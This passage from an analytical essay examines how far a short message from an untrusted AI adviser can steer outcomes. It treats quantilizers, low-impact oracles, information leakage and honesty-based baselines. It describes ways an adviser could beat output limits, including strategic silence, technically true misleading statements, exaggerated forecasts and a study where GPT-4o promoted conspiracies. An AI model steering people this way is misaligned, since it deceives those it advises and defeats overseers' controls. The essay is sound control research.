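2. Assume that the base distribution favours short descriptions enough that those of at most n bits have a fixed share of the total probability. Then s has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c) for some constant c.
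3. Rank all strategies by the goal and take the top 2^−(n+c). Since s alone would fill that fraction, everything in it is at least as good as s.

The second direction is that the optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer:

1. Take a fixed pseudo-random program that generates a long list of strategies sampled from the base distribution. On average, one in 2^n is in the top 2^−n.
2. Search the list for the first such strategy. The chance that the first C × 2^n entries contain none is about e^−C. For C = 10, this is one in 22,000.
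3. Send the position of that strategy on the list. This takes n bits plus the logarithm of C, or 3.3 extra bits for C = 10. A fixed number of further bits describes the program and tells the receiver to carry out the strategy at that position.

Both directions depend on how messages encode strategies. The first needs a base distribution in which an n-bit strategy comes up about once in 2^n times. When a reader asked about this, itaibn0 suggested that random behaviour might produce such a distribution naturally, for example if a strategy ends by switching the system off, so that any remaining bits have no effect. A prefix-free code builds in the same property. The second direction needs a receiver that can run a program to reconstruct the list, which an office that understands only eight supplier names can't do. As in the case of stored content, the message can be short because the receiver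 already has the means to generate the strategies.

In itaibn0's view, the equivalence makes quantilizers a failure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers who proposed them had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally dissatisfied with that approach. If a quantilizer is only a bounded-output optimizer in another form, it adds nothing to the approach they already had.

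This conclusion goes too far, partly because of the constant. A constant of a few bits may matter little when we compare how well two systems achieve a goal, but a constant of ten bits raises a limit on risk by a factor of 1,024.

The main reply in the discussion was that a quantilizer can use any base distribution, and that its safety and usefulness depend on which one. A coffee-making robot with random motor commands as its base would mostly twitch on the floor, so q would have to be extremely small to produce any coffee. A much larger q would be enough if the base were human behaviour, as when an AI uses two bits to choose the random seed for an imitator of humans.

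I think the reply is correct, because the first direction of the argument fails for a human base distribution. A harmful strategy might take only 20 bits to describe even though people almost never carry it out. A quantilizer with q = 2^−20 would then be very unlikely to choose it, while an optimizer that can send any 20-bit description could choose it every time. The second direction still works, since an optimizer can use its bits to pick from a list of sampled human actions. But the designers would have to ensure that the receiver reads every message as a position on that list.

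## No answer as the baseline

People who worry about an AI's advice usually want to know whether consulting the AI made E more likely. To find out, we compare the probability of E with the AI's answer to its probability with no answer, and k does not limit the ratio of the two.

Suppose the purchasing staff have never heard of firm H. Without an answer they can't choose it, so the baseline risk is zero. If the adviser names H in a 3-bit message and this raises H's probability of winning the contract to 0.8, the steering factor is infinite.

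Even a zero-bit answer can greatly change the outcome compared with no answer. An adviser that can only say "Go" has one possible message, so k = 0 and the counting bound is 2^0 = 1. This bound is correct when the baseline is a random message, since that message would also be "Go", but it is badly wrong when the baseline is silence and a demolition crew is waiting to hear "Go" before it starts.

### Why the proof does not carry over

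In the basic bound, a dangerous message raises its own baseline because it is one of the messages in the average. The risk without an answer, s, does not depend on the message, so it would stay the same if the adviser found a more persuasive way to recommend H.

The general form of the bound leads to the same conclusion. We can add silence to the eight names as a ninth option. The no-answer baseline then gives silence a probability of 1 and each name a probability of 0, so the worst-case ratio W is infinite for any adviser that might name a firm.

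We can watch the limit disappear by mixing the two baselines. Suppose the office usually gets silence, but in a fraction λ of cases it gets a random name that it takes for the adviser's answer. Each name has a baseline probability of λ/8, so an adviser that always names a firm has a steering factor of at most 8/λ. With s = 0.001, as in the original example, this gives:

| Share of random names (λ) | Baseline risk | Steering factor | Limit (8/λ) |
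|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1175 | 6.8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0127 | 63 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.0022 | 370 | 800 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 800 | none |

In most offices s would be small but not exactly zero, since a salesman for H might call. If H would win once in 10,000 purchases without the AI, the steering factor is 8,000, and if it would win once in a million, the factor is 800,000. If H never wins in 3,000 purchases without the AI, then by the rule of three s is below about 0.001 with 95% confidence, so the factor is above about 800. No number of purchases without a win for H can put an upper limit on the factor, because s could still be zero.

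The bound still fails when the receiver is sensible and the sender is truthful. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict. With no further information, the judge always acquits. A prosecutor who wants convictions may design the investigation but must report its result honestly. The prosecutor's best design returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. The result is therefore "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of the defendants with that result are guilty, and at even odds the judge in this model convicts.

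One bit has raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60%, although the judge knows what the prosecutor is trying to do. If the judge instead got one of the two results at random and believed it, the conviction rate would be 50%, so the steering factor against a random message is only 1.2. (A limit against no answer does return if the receiver is trying to bring about E, but this judge isn't trying to convict.)

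A one-bit label also seems to have more than doubled an error rate in a real experiment. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed chest X-rays to radiologists, first without a label and later with a "Normal" or "Abnormal" label that supposedly came from an AI. On four cancers that the researchers had deliberately labelled "Normal", the radiologists missed 2.7% without the label and 33.0% with it when they believed that the label would stay in the patient's file, a 12-fold increase. The size of the increase is very uncertain because the 2.7% comes from five radiologists reading four images each.

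### Never consulted, out of order or silent

"No answer" can describe an office that never consulted the AI, an office that knows the AI is out of order, or an office that asked a working AI and heard nothing. The probability of E may differ in each case.

An office that has relied on an AI for years may do worse during an outage than an office that never had one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews some evidence from colonoscopy, a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors whose clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. In procedures without the software, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in the patients could explain the drop.

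A Norwegian trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using similar software. The share of procedures in which experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors it was 31.9% and 36.3%, and neither change was statistically significant. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about those three individually. But it was larger than the Polish study and planned in advance, so a loss of skill is still only a possibility.

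If such a loss did occur, using an outage as the baseline would overstate the AI's benefit. Suppose doctors using the software found adenomas in 28.4% of patients, the same rate the Polish doctors had before they ever used it. The software would have brought no improvement over that earlier rate, but it would appear to add six percentage points when compared with the Polish doctors' later unaided rate of 22.4%.

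Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, similarly distinguish between a world in which an AI never acted and one in which it stops acting from now on. They find problems with both as targets for an AI's behaviour. An AI that tries to keep the world as it would have been without it has a reason to undo its earlier effects, even if people have since built on them. Stopping now can also do harm, as when a self-driving car does nothing on a bend and crashes. Similarly, if an adviser is guiding someone through a long procedure and silence halfway through is very dangerous, even bad advice will have a low steering factor when measured against silence.

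The baseline also depends on what people do when no answer comes. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if their AI failed to switch on, its designers would probably just try again. Suppose that after an outage, the office asks again later in 90% of cases and gets the adviser's usual answer. H then wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.7201, so the steering factor is only 1.1, even though the adviser has as much influence as before.

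Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual Oracle" that earns a reward only on rare occasions, when an automatic system hides its answer from everyone and scores it against what actually happens. Its best policy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. But they warn that if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best prediction may take the second one's influence into account. The designers must therefore leave the question unanswered whenever the first oracle's answer is hidden.

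### Silence from a working adviser

If the office knows that the adviser is working, silence counts as a message, so the list of messages has nine entries, or 3.17 bits. Suppose the office will renew H's contract unless the adviser names another firm by noon. The adviser can then bring about E by doing nothing. The ceiling on the probability of E is the sum of nine risks instead of eight, and in this example the risk from silence alone is close to 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise include a blank answer in the list of allowed answers when they define which questions are suitable for an oracle.

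Computer scientists have studied how machines can use silence to communicate without sending a message. Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022) explain in *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* that silence can be informative only if the receiver thought a real message was possible. An office that never consulted the adviser wasn't expecting a message, so it learns nothing from not receiving one.

*Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) describes what a receiver can infer when no message arrives. Suppose a source always sends a message if some condition is false. If the source is reliable, silence shows that the condition is true. If the source might have failed, silence shows only that either the condition is true or the source has failed. A receiver that knows the source has failed can't infer anything about the condition from silence.

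Silence is more persuasive from a more reliable adviser. Suppose an office has an adviser check contracts before it signs them. 10% of the contracts have a serious problem, and the adviser reports every problem unless it is out of order. If it is out of order half the time and the office can't tell when, about one in 19 of the contracts it is silent about has a problem. If it is out of order only 1% of the time, the figure is about one in 900. The office would then have good reason to sign when the adviser is silent, so a dishonest adviser with the same record could get a bad contract signed by saying nothing about a problem it had found.

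Asking several advisers helps only against breakdowns. Goren and Moses show that if at most f sources can fail and f + 1 of them are silent, the receiver can conclude that the condition is true, because at least one of the silent sources must be working. This result assumes that sources follow the agreed rules until they crash, so it doesn't cover advisers that break the rules deliberately, which could all stay silent.

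Experiments with mammograms suggest that people treat silence as an all-clear. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British readers looked for cancers with and without software that marks suspicious areas. On cancers the software failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the software. If E is a missed cancer, its probability rose from 29% to 61%, a steering factor of 2.1. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which readers found 46% of such cancers without software and 21% with it, a factor of about 1.5. Both studies are small, and the British one used a set of images with an unusually large number of software errors, but anyone who counted the missing mark as zero bits would have expected no effect.

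Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, attributes this to over-reliance, where people depend on the software's marks instead of their own judgement. In her experiments, volunteers with no medical training missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each image before seeing the marks than when the marks appeared with the image. A purchasing office could similarly make a provisional choice before it looks for the adviser's answer.

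### Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact proposal

Armstrong and Levinstein use a no-answer baseline to define an AI that changes the world very little. They give the AI a score to maximise, U = u − μR, where u rewards an ordinary task, such as filtering spam, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The AI can get close to the upper limit of u without much difficulty. The proposal works only if the AI maximises U, whereas the counting bound holds whatever the adviser's aims are.

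Armstrong and Levinstein measure the penalty against a world in which the AI stays off because something blocks its switch-on signal. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. R measures how much the probabilities of possible futures given X differ from their probabilities given not-X. These conditional probabilities don't depend on how often the signal fails, so the designers can make failures extremely rare and use the AI almost every time.

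The two worlds should differ only through what the AI does. *Reduced impact AI* points out that switching the AI on in front of the press would itself change the world, because everyone would know whether it had worked. The sealed box is meant to prevent this by keeping the switch-on private.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a finer comparison in a comment on Armstrong's post *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015). Under his scheme, the designers don't run the AI in 1% of cases, and in another 1% they run it and shred its output. Any difference in outcomes between the two must come from side effects of running the AI. To bound the effect of a message, it would be useful to compare shredding the output with reading it, since the AI runs in both cases and only the message differs.

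Armstrong and Levinstein then look for a way to measure the difference between the world with the AI and the world without it. KL divergence, the standard choice, averages the logarithm of the ratio between a world's probability given X and its probability given not-X. The signal gets through in every world that is possible given X and in none that is possible given not-X, so every world has probability zero under one of the two conditions. The divergence is therefore infinite in both directions, and it would be infinite even if the AI switched on and then did nothing. The no-answer baseline for messages has the same defect, because it gives zero probability to something the adviser actually does.

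They first suggest using a measure of divergence that has an upper limit, though they leave open whether this would work. Their second suggestion is to describe each world only by a very large number of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on all the variables then count as the same, even if the AI is on in one and off in the other. The variables must not directly reveal whether the AI is on, so the designers would leave out its own electricity use but could include the whole county's.

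R could then be the largest difference between any description's two probabilities, which never exceeds 1. A steering factor is a ratio, so it could still be infinite. If one of the variables records who has the contract and H never wins it without the AI, we again divide by zero.

### A stand-in that answers when the AI is off

If nothing else in the box could have written a readable message, receiving one would prove that the AI is on, just as the signal does. Armstrong and Levinstein's design therefore includes a stand-in, which could be a random generator, a chatbot, a human, or a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a person's brain). The stand-in makes a message possible whether or not the AI is on. It is separate from their two replies to the problem with KL divergence.

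The penalty would now push the AI to imitate the stand-in perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the stand-in. To get better advice, Armstrong and Levinstein compare only worlds in which the advice worked. The users announce that the advice was good if, for example, their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The AI must then keep the world similar to one in which the stand-in's advice succeeded by luck. Armstrong and Levinstein want such luck to be reasonably common, so that the comparison world isn't a strange one.

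In the stock-picking case, the stand-in picks at random from 1,000 stocks, which limits the AI to a steering factor of 1,000, or 9.97 bits. An AI that picked the year's best performer 60% of the time would have a factor of 600, or 9.2 bits. The same limit applies to harmful targets. If buying one particular stock would ruin the users, the AI can make that purchase at most 1,000 times as likely as the stand-in does.

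The limit of 1,000 comes entirely from having the stand-in pick a stock at random. If the stand-in sent nothing, a user might leave the money in the bank and would have no chance of buying the best stock, making the AI's steering factor infinite. Another user might do some research and find the best stock one time in 100, so the factor could be at most 100.

Armstrong argued in the 2015 post that a brain emulation isn't necessary, because the stand-in only has to be something that could credibly have produced the AI's message. With a chatbot in that role, the AI would in effect be the "luckiest chatbot". Another option is to collect answers from people online and have the AI choose the best one, or pick one at random if the AI is off.

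When a stand-in sends a message in place of a blocked signal, the baseline is no longer "no answer", and the limit depends on the stand-in. A random generator with 2^k equally likely messages restores the factor of 2^k. If the stand-in is a chatbot that would name H once in 50,000 answers, the limit for naming H is a factor of 50,000, however few bits the name takes.

In the supplier example, H wins with probability 0.001 if the office gets no answer and 0.1175 if a stand-in sends a random name that the office believes. Installing the stand-in therefore makes H 117.5 times as likely to win before the AI has chosen anything. The AI's choice of message multiplies the probability by another 6.8, which brings the total to the original factor of 800. The counting bound limits only the factor of 6.8. The factor of 117.5 comes from the office's willingness to act on any name it receives, and it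 would be infinite if the staff had never heard of H.

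## The best decision without the adviser's information as the baseline

An office that gets no answer still has to choose a supplier, and it will usually try to choose well. If E is something the receiver is trying to bring about, the baseline can therefore be the highest probability of E the receiver could achieve alone. A k-bit answer can raise the probability of E to at most 2^k times this baseline.

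### The guessing argument

Suppose a receiver wants E and would act on a k-bit answer from the adviser. Without the adviser, the receiver could pick one of the 2^k possible answers at random and act on that. In every case, there is a probability of 2^−k that this is the answer the adviser would have sent, and the receiver then does exactly what it would have done with the advice. Guessing therefore brings about E at least 2^−k times as often as the advice does. The best unaided decision is at least as good as guessing, so

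probability of E with the answer ≤ 2^k × probability of E under the best unaided decision.

Suppose a contract is equally likely to be in any of 10,000 boxes, and a searcher has time to open only one. Without a hint, the chance of finding it is 1 in 10,000. If the boxes are in eight groups of 1,250, a 3-bit hint can identify the group that contains the contract, which raises the chance to 1 in 1,250, or 8 in 10,000.

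Unequal groups give the same result. If seven of the groups have one box each, the hint reveals the exact box in 7 cases out of 10,000. In the other 9,993 cases the searcher has a 1 in 9,993 chance, which adds another 1 in 10,000.

The hint also can't reduce the effort by more than a factor of eight, because a searcher with enough time could act on each of the eight possible hints in turn until they found the contract.

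This argument applies even to a receiver who lacks the time or skill to work out the right answer, because they can still guess it. "The best unaided decision" can therefore mean the best one within the receiver's actual limits. But the receiver needs the list of possible answers and must be able to act on each of them. For example, an office that has never heard of firm H can't guess its name without the list.

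A receiver who already knows a lot has less to gain from an adviser. If the office wants the best of the eight suppliers and has no idea which it is, a perfect adviser raises its chance of success from 1/8 to 1, the full factor of 8. If the office's own records let it find the best supplier half the time, no adviser can more than double its chance.

### Min-entropy leakage

Computer scientists make the same comparison in quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's output reveals about a secret. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) measures a leak by how much it helps someone guess the secret in one try. The secret's *vulnerability* is the probability of its most likely value, which is the best chance of guessing it without seeing the output. The *min-entropy* is the base-2 logarithm of one over the vulnerability.

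Someone who sees the output can guess the value that is most likely given that output. The vulnerability after the leak is the chance that this guess is right, averaged over the possible outputs. The *min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the vulnerability after the leak divided by the vulnerability before it. In the search example, the vulnerability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, so the leakage is 3 bits. Smith proves that if all values of the secret are equally likely and the secret determines the output, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which is why the sizes of the groups made no difference.

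Most researchers in the field had been using mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), course slides based on Smith's paper, says a measure of leakage should be zero if the output reveals nothing and otherwise proportional to how much the leak matters for security. Mutual information meets only the first requirement.

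Smith shows this with two programs that each take an 80-bit secret number. One outputs the whole number if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The other always outputs its last 11 bits.

| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the secret | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number if a multiple of 8 | 10.2 bits | 1 in 8 | about 77 bits |
| Last 11 bits | 11 bits | 1 in 590 billion billion | 11 bits |

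Measured by mutual information, the first program is slightly safer, although it reveals the entire secret an eighth of the time. For the same reason, a limit on an adviser's answers has to apply to the number of possible answers, not to the average information in them. An adviser that says "nothing to report" seven times out of eight may convey little on average and still tell the receiver everything the rest of the time.

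### Goals other than guessing a secret

A receiver usually has a goal other than guessing a secret exactly. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues represent such goals with a gain function, which scores each possible choice in each case (*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, 2012). If the score is the probability that the choice brings about E, the best expected score without the output is the baseline we have been using. The paper's "Miracle Theorem" limits how much the output can raise the best expected score, for every gain function and every set of beliefs about the case.

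The limit is sometimes tighter than 2^k. Let P(m|x) be the probability that the adviser sends message m in case x, and let c(m) be the largest value of P(m|x) over all cases. Let a(m) be the receiver's action after message m, and let g(a, x) be the probability of E if the receiver takes action a in case x. Then

probability of E with the answer = sum over m and x of P(x) × P(m|x) × g(a(m), x)

≤ sum over m of c(m) × (sum over x of P(x) × g(a(m), x))

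≤ (sum of c(m)) × probability of E under the best unaided decision.

The bracket in the second line is the probability of E if the receiver takes the action a(m) in every case. A receiver can do that without any advice, so the bracket can't exceed the baseline. Each c(m) is at most 1, so their sum is at most 2^k.

If the adviser sends the same message in every case, the sum is 1 and the advice can't help. Random errors also reduce the sum. Suppose a device the adviser doesn't control replaces half of the adviser's 3-bit answers with random ones. No message can then have a probability above 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625, so the factor is at most 8 × 0.5625 = 4.5.

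Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prove the limit this way for someone guessing an unknown fact related to the secret. They show that it still holds, on average, if the guesser decides what to guess only after seeing the output. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know what the receiver wants, as long as the baseline is the receiver's best attempt at getting it.

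The same factor can describe very different gains. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim and colleagues consider a system that stores 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one password. The chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which makes no practical difference. The chance of guessing one password correctly, for a user of the guesser's choice, rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 2^10, which is a leakage of 10 bits.

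The guessing argument also limits how much the answer can raise the probability of an outcome the receiver wants. Without the answer, the receiver's chance of success is still at least 1/2^k of what it would be with the answer, so the answer can add at most 1 − 2^−k. This limit is 50 percentage points for one bit and 87.5 for three.

None of this works for a score that can be negative. An investor who is equally likely to gain or lose $1 has an expected gain of zero. A correct one-bit tip raises it to $1, which is not a finite multiple of zero.

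### Outcomes the receiver is not seeking

In information flow, the attacker reads the output and wants to guess the secret, so it makes sense to assume that they would have made their best guess without the output. With an untrusted AI, the attacker may be the sender, and the receiver may have no wish to bring about E.

In the supplier example, E is the event that H gets the contract, and "the best unaided decision" could mean two things. If it means the decision most likely to bring about E, the office can sign with H, so the baseline risk is 1 and the steering factor is 0.8. The 2^k limit holds, but it is useless because it compares the adviser with an office that is already trying to hire H.

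If "the best decision" means the best one for the office's own purposes, the office will probably choose some other firm. If H's chance is then 0.001, as with no answer, the steering factor is again 800 and the limit of 8 fails.

The judge and prosecutor from the previous section show both effects with a single bit of advice. Since 30% of defendants are guilty, acquitting everyone gives the right verdict 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's evidence, the judge convicts all the guilty (30% of defendants) and acquits 4/7 of the innocent (40% of defendants), so the verdict is still right 70% of the time. The steering factor is therefore 1 for a correct verdict, but it is infinite for a conviction because the conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%.

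The bound is also only an upper limit on success. A receiver who knew exactly how the adviser behaved could ignore misleading answers and would do at least as well on average as with no adviser. Real receivers can do worse, as the participants in the drone experiment did when they deferred to a robot that disagreed at random.

The guessing argument does protect against a receiver who is trying to cause harm. A thief who has one try at a random four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the safe. A 3-bit answer from an AI can't raise this above 8 in 10,000, even if the AI has the code and uses all 3 bits to help the thief. The protection disappears quickly as answers get longer. A 13-bit answer could raise the chance to 82%, and 14 bits are enough to state the code.

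### Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control

Control theory has a similar result for a controller, a device that acts on a system to bring it into a desired state. A *closed-loop* controller observes the system before acting, and an *open-loop* controller does not. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd ask how much an observation can help.

They measure control by entropy, the average uncertainty about the system's state in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of 2^n states has an entropy of n bits, and a system whose state is certain has an entropy of zero. Their theorem is

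entropy reduction with observation ≤ largest entropy reduction without observation + mutual information,

where the mutual information is the amount that the controller learns about the system's state by observing it. Each bit learned can remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

The simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, both actions leave the entropy at one bit. If it can, it learns one bit and flips the switch only when the switch is on, which lowers the entropy by one bit, to zero. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller learns 0.53 bits and lowers the entropy by the same amount.

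The theorem is easiest to prove by considering what the controller knows after the observation. Touchette and Lloyd's later *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* uses these steps:

1. Once the controller has made its observation, it acts like an open-loop controller that starts with better information about the state. Its remaining uncertainty is, on average, the original entropy minus the mutual information.
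2. Its action can then remove at most as much entropy as the best open-loop action can remove from any starting distribution.
3. Someone who doesn't know what the controller observed is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. Ignoring the observation therefore can't make the final entropy any lower.

The later paper takes the maximum over all starting distributions because of the second step. An action may remove little entropy from the original distribution but a lot from the narrower one left after an observation.

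For example, suppose a machine is equally likely to be in state 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its entropy is 2 bits. Action A moves state 2 to state 1 and leaves the others alone. Action B moves states 3 and 4 to state 1, state 1 to state 3, and state 2 to state 4. Without an observation, either action leaves the machine in state 1 half the time and in each of two other states a quarter of the time, so the entropy falls by 0.5 bits to 1.5 bits.

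Now suppose the controller learns one bit, whether the state is in the first pair or the second. It uses A for the first pair and B for the second, so the machine always ends in state 1. The entropy falls by 2 bits, more than the limit of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits we would get by using only the original distribution. The correct limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, because A can remove a full bit if the machine is known to be in state 1 or 2.

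The guessing argument needs no such correction. The best unaided chance of ending in state 1 is 1/2, and the observed bit doubles it.

Touchette and Lloyd also use the theorem to calculate how much a controller must learn. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow quickly. If every available action multiplies the spread of possible states by at least 2^λ, uncertainty about the state grows by at least λ bits per step when the controller can't observe the system. To keep that uncertainty from growing, a controller has to learn at least λ bits per step.

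### What an adviser knows and what it says

The theorem counts the bits of information a controller has about the system, regardless of how many bits it sends. If an adviser has read a million bits of records and runs the system itself, its allowance could be as high as a million bits even though it sends no messages. An adviser that has observed nothing has no allowance, even if it writes a million-bit plan.

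The message's length matters if the adviser can affect the system only by sending k bits to a receiver. The receiver is then the controller, and it can get at most k bits of information about the system from the message.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which state the system ends up in. If a switch is certain to be off and a controller flips it, the entropy is zero before and after, but the probability that the switch is on rises from 0 to 1. The controller doesn't need to observe anything to do this. A limit on entropy reduction therefore can't replace a limit on the probability of a particular harmful outcome.

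### The password and the million-bit channel

Wentworth asked whether observing N bits can add at most N bits of optimization. The answer is no for Wentworth's own measure, the channel's capacity to carry information about the sender's goal, although Touchette and Lloyd may seem to have already answered yes. The counterexample is the million-bit channel from the first section, which outputs zero if the 50-bit password is wrong.

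This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem because entropy reduction and capacity are different quantities. Without the password, the output is almost always zero, so it has hardly any entropy to remove. A sender who has the password and a fixed goal also produces a predictable output. The password greatly increases the number of outputs the sender can choose from, and only capacity measures that increase.

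The guessing argument applies to observations as well as messages. A sender who can't see the password can guess one of the 2^50 possible passwords and do whatever would be best if the guess were right. If the target is any million-bit output other than zero, a sender who guesses produces it with probability 2^−50, while one who knows the password produces it with certainty. Knowing the password therefore raises the probability by a factor of 2^50, the maximum possible with 50 observed bits.

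The gain in capacity has little to do with this factor, as two smaller examples show: the toy environment with a single hidden bit and the million-bit channel with a one-bit password.

| Environment | Bits observed | Capacity before and after observing | Probability of a chosen outcome before and after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bit, one-bit action | 1 | 0 and 1 bit | 1/2 and 1 | 2 |
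| One-bit password | 1 | about 500,000 and 1 million bits | 1/2 and 1 | 2 |
| 50-bit password | 50 | about a billionth of a bit and 1 million bits | 2^−50 and 1 | 2^50 |

One observed bit adds one bit of capacity in the first environment and half a million bits in the second, but it doubles the probability of a chosen outcome in both. The capacity can grow so much because the password helps the sender with any message. Each of the roughly 2^1,000,000 possible targets becomes 2^50 times as likely when the sender aims for it.

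A sender who knows the password makes the target 2^1,000,050 times as likely as a random transmission does (see the first section). Knowing the password contributes a factor of only 2^50. The other factor, 2^1,000,000, comes from choosing the message, which a sender without the password can do just as well.

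## An honest answer as the baseline

An adviser can change what people do by telling them something true. Suppose H has made the best bid and the purchasing office doesn't know it. If the adviser says so, H's chance of winning rises from 0.001 to 0.8. The steering factor is 800 relative to no answer, even though the office got the help it asked for. Relative to an honest answer, the factor is 1, because an honest adviser would have sent the same message. With this baseline, the factor excludes the effect of true information and measures only the effect of departing from the honest answer.

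In the original supplier example, the honest answer names another firm, and the factor is 40. The message and the office's response are the same in both versions, so someone has to know which bid was best to tell whether the factor is 1 or 40.

### One honest answer

If only one answer is honest, the baseline gives that answer a probability of 1 and every other answer a probability of 0. The worst-case ratio W is then infinite for any adviser that might send something else, so the length of the answer sets no limit on how far it can steer the outcome. Suppose an AI inspector gives a one-bit report on whether a chemical plant is safe to restart. The operators always restart after "safe", and after "unsafe" they restart one time in a million. If the plant is unsafe, a false "safe" makes a restart a million times as likely as the honest answer would.

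The steering factor can again have a limit if we average over many cases and the response depends only on the message. An adviser brings about E most often by always sending the most dangerous message. If that message is the honest one in a fraction h of cases, an honest adviser brings about E at least h times as often as that, so the steering factor is at most 1/h. If each of the eight suppliers is the best equally often, h is 1/8 and the limit is 8, the same as with a random message as the baseline. If H is the best supplier in one case in a thousand, the limit is 1,000.

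But if E is a harm, the response usually depends on the case. Suppose E is the restart of an unsafe plant. The message "safe" leads to E only when it is false, and an honest inspector never sends it then. Averaging doesn't help, however often "safe" is the honest answer.

### Several honest answers

Sometimes N answers are equally honest. If the baseline picks one of them at random, each has a probability of 1/N, so an adviser that gives only honest answers can make E at most N times as likely as it is under the baseline. Suppose H and two other firms made equally good bids. Picking one of the three at random gives H the contract with probability (0.8 + 2 × 0.02)/3 = 0.28, so an adviser that names H has a steering factor of 0.8/0.28 ≈ 2.9. The limit of 3 is tighter than the counting limit of 8, but it doesn't apply to an adviser that names one of the five worse firms.

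Forecasts can have several honest versions because people react to them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

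p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The probability of a run equals the forecast p when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the AI can honestly forecast 10%, 60% or 90%. A random choice among the three leads to a run 53% of the time. An AI that always picks 90% has a steering factor of 1.7 against that baseline, but a factor of 9 against an AI that always picks 10%. Lying adds little, because even a forecast of 100% would produce a run 94.6% of the time. A designer who only prevented the AI from lying would therefore leave almost all of its influence intact.

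Rewarding accuracy doesn't reliably produce honest forecasts either. The quadratic score, a common reward for forecasters, is twice the probability they gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities they gave. Under this score, honest forecasts earn the most on average if forecasts can't affect events. In the bank example, however, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each earn 0.82 on average and the honest 60% earns 0.52, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.892. The AI would do best by exaggerating, which also makes a run more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a forecast's influence on events is bounded, some scores for yes-or-no questions bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

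### Who decides what is honest

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the AI forecaster knows how each forecast would change events and that the people asking for the forecast do not. Those people can't list the honest forecasts, so they can't check whether the AI has chosen one. Judges face the same problem with any adviser that knows more than they do. To calculate the baseline risk, they need to know what an honest adviser with the same information would have said, but if they knew that, they would have little need for the adviser. If they accept the adviser's own account, it can call any answer honest and claim a steering factor of 1. Judging is easier when the truth comes out later, but by then the answer has already had its effect.

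Checking each statement separately is easier, but true statements can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes.

An experiment with conspiracy theories suggests how much influence an AI keeps when most of its statements are true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for it. An automated fact-check classified about 91% of the theories as false. With no instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 22.8% of its checkable claims were false. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, 5.9% of its claims were false and belief still rose by 4.6 points. Part of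 the drop came from conversations where the AI didn't argue for the theory. Where it did, its effect was 64% as large as it had been without the instruction.

A rule against false statements would therefore have allowed most of what this AI said. An honest baseline has to require more of the adviser, such as including the facts that count against its conclusion, and people can disagree about which facts those are.

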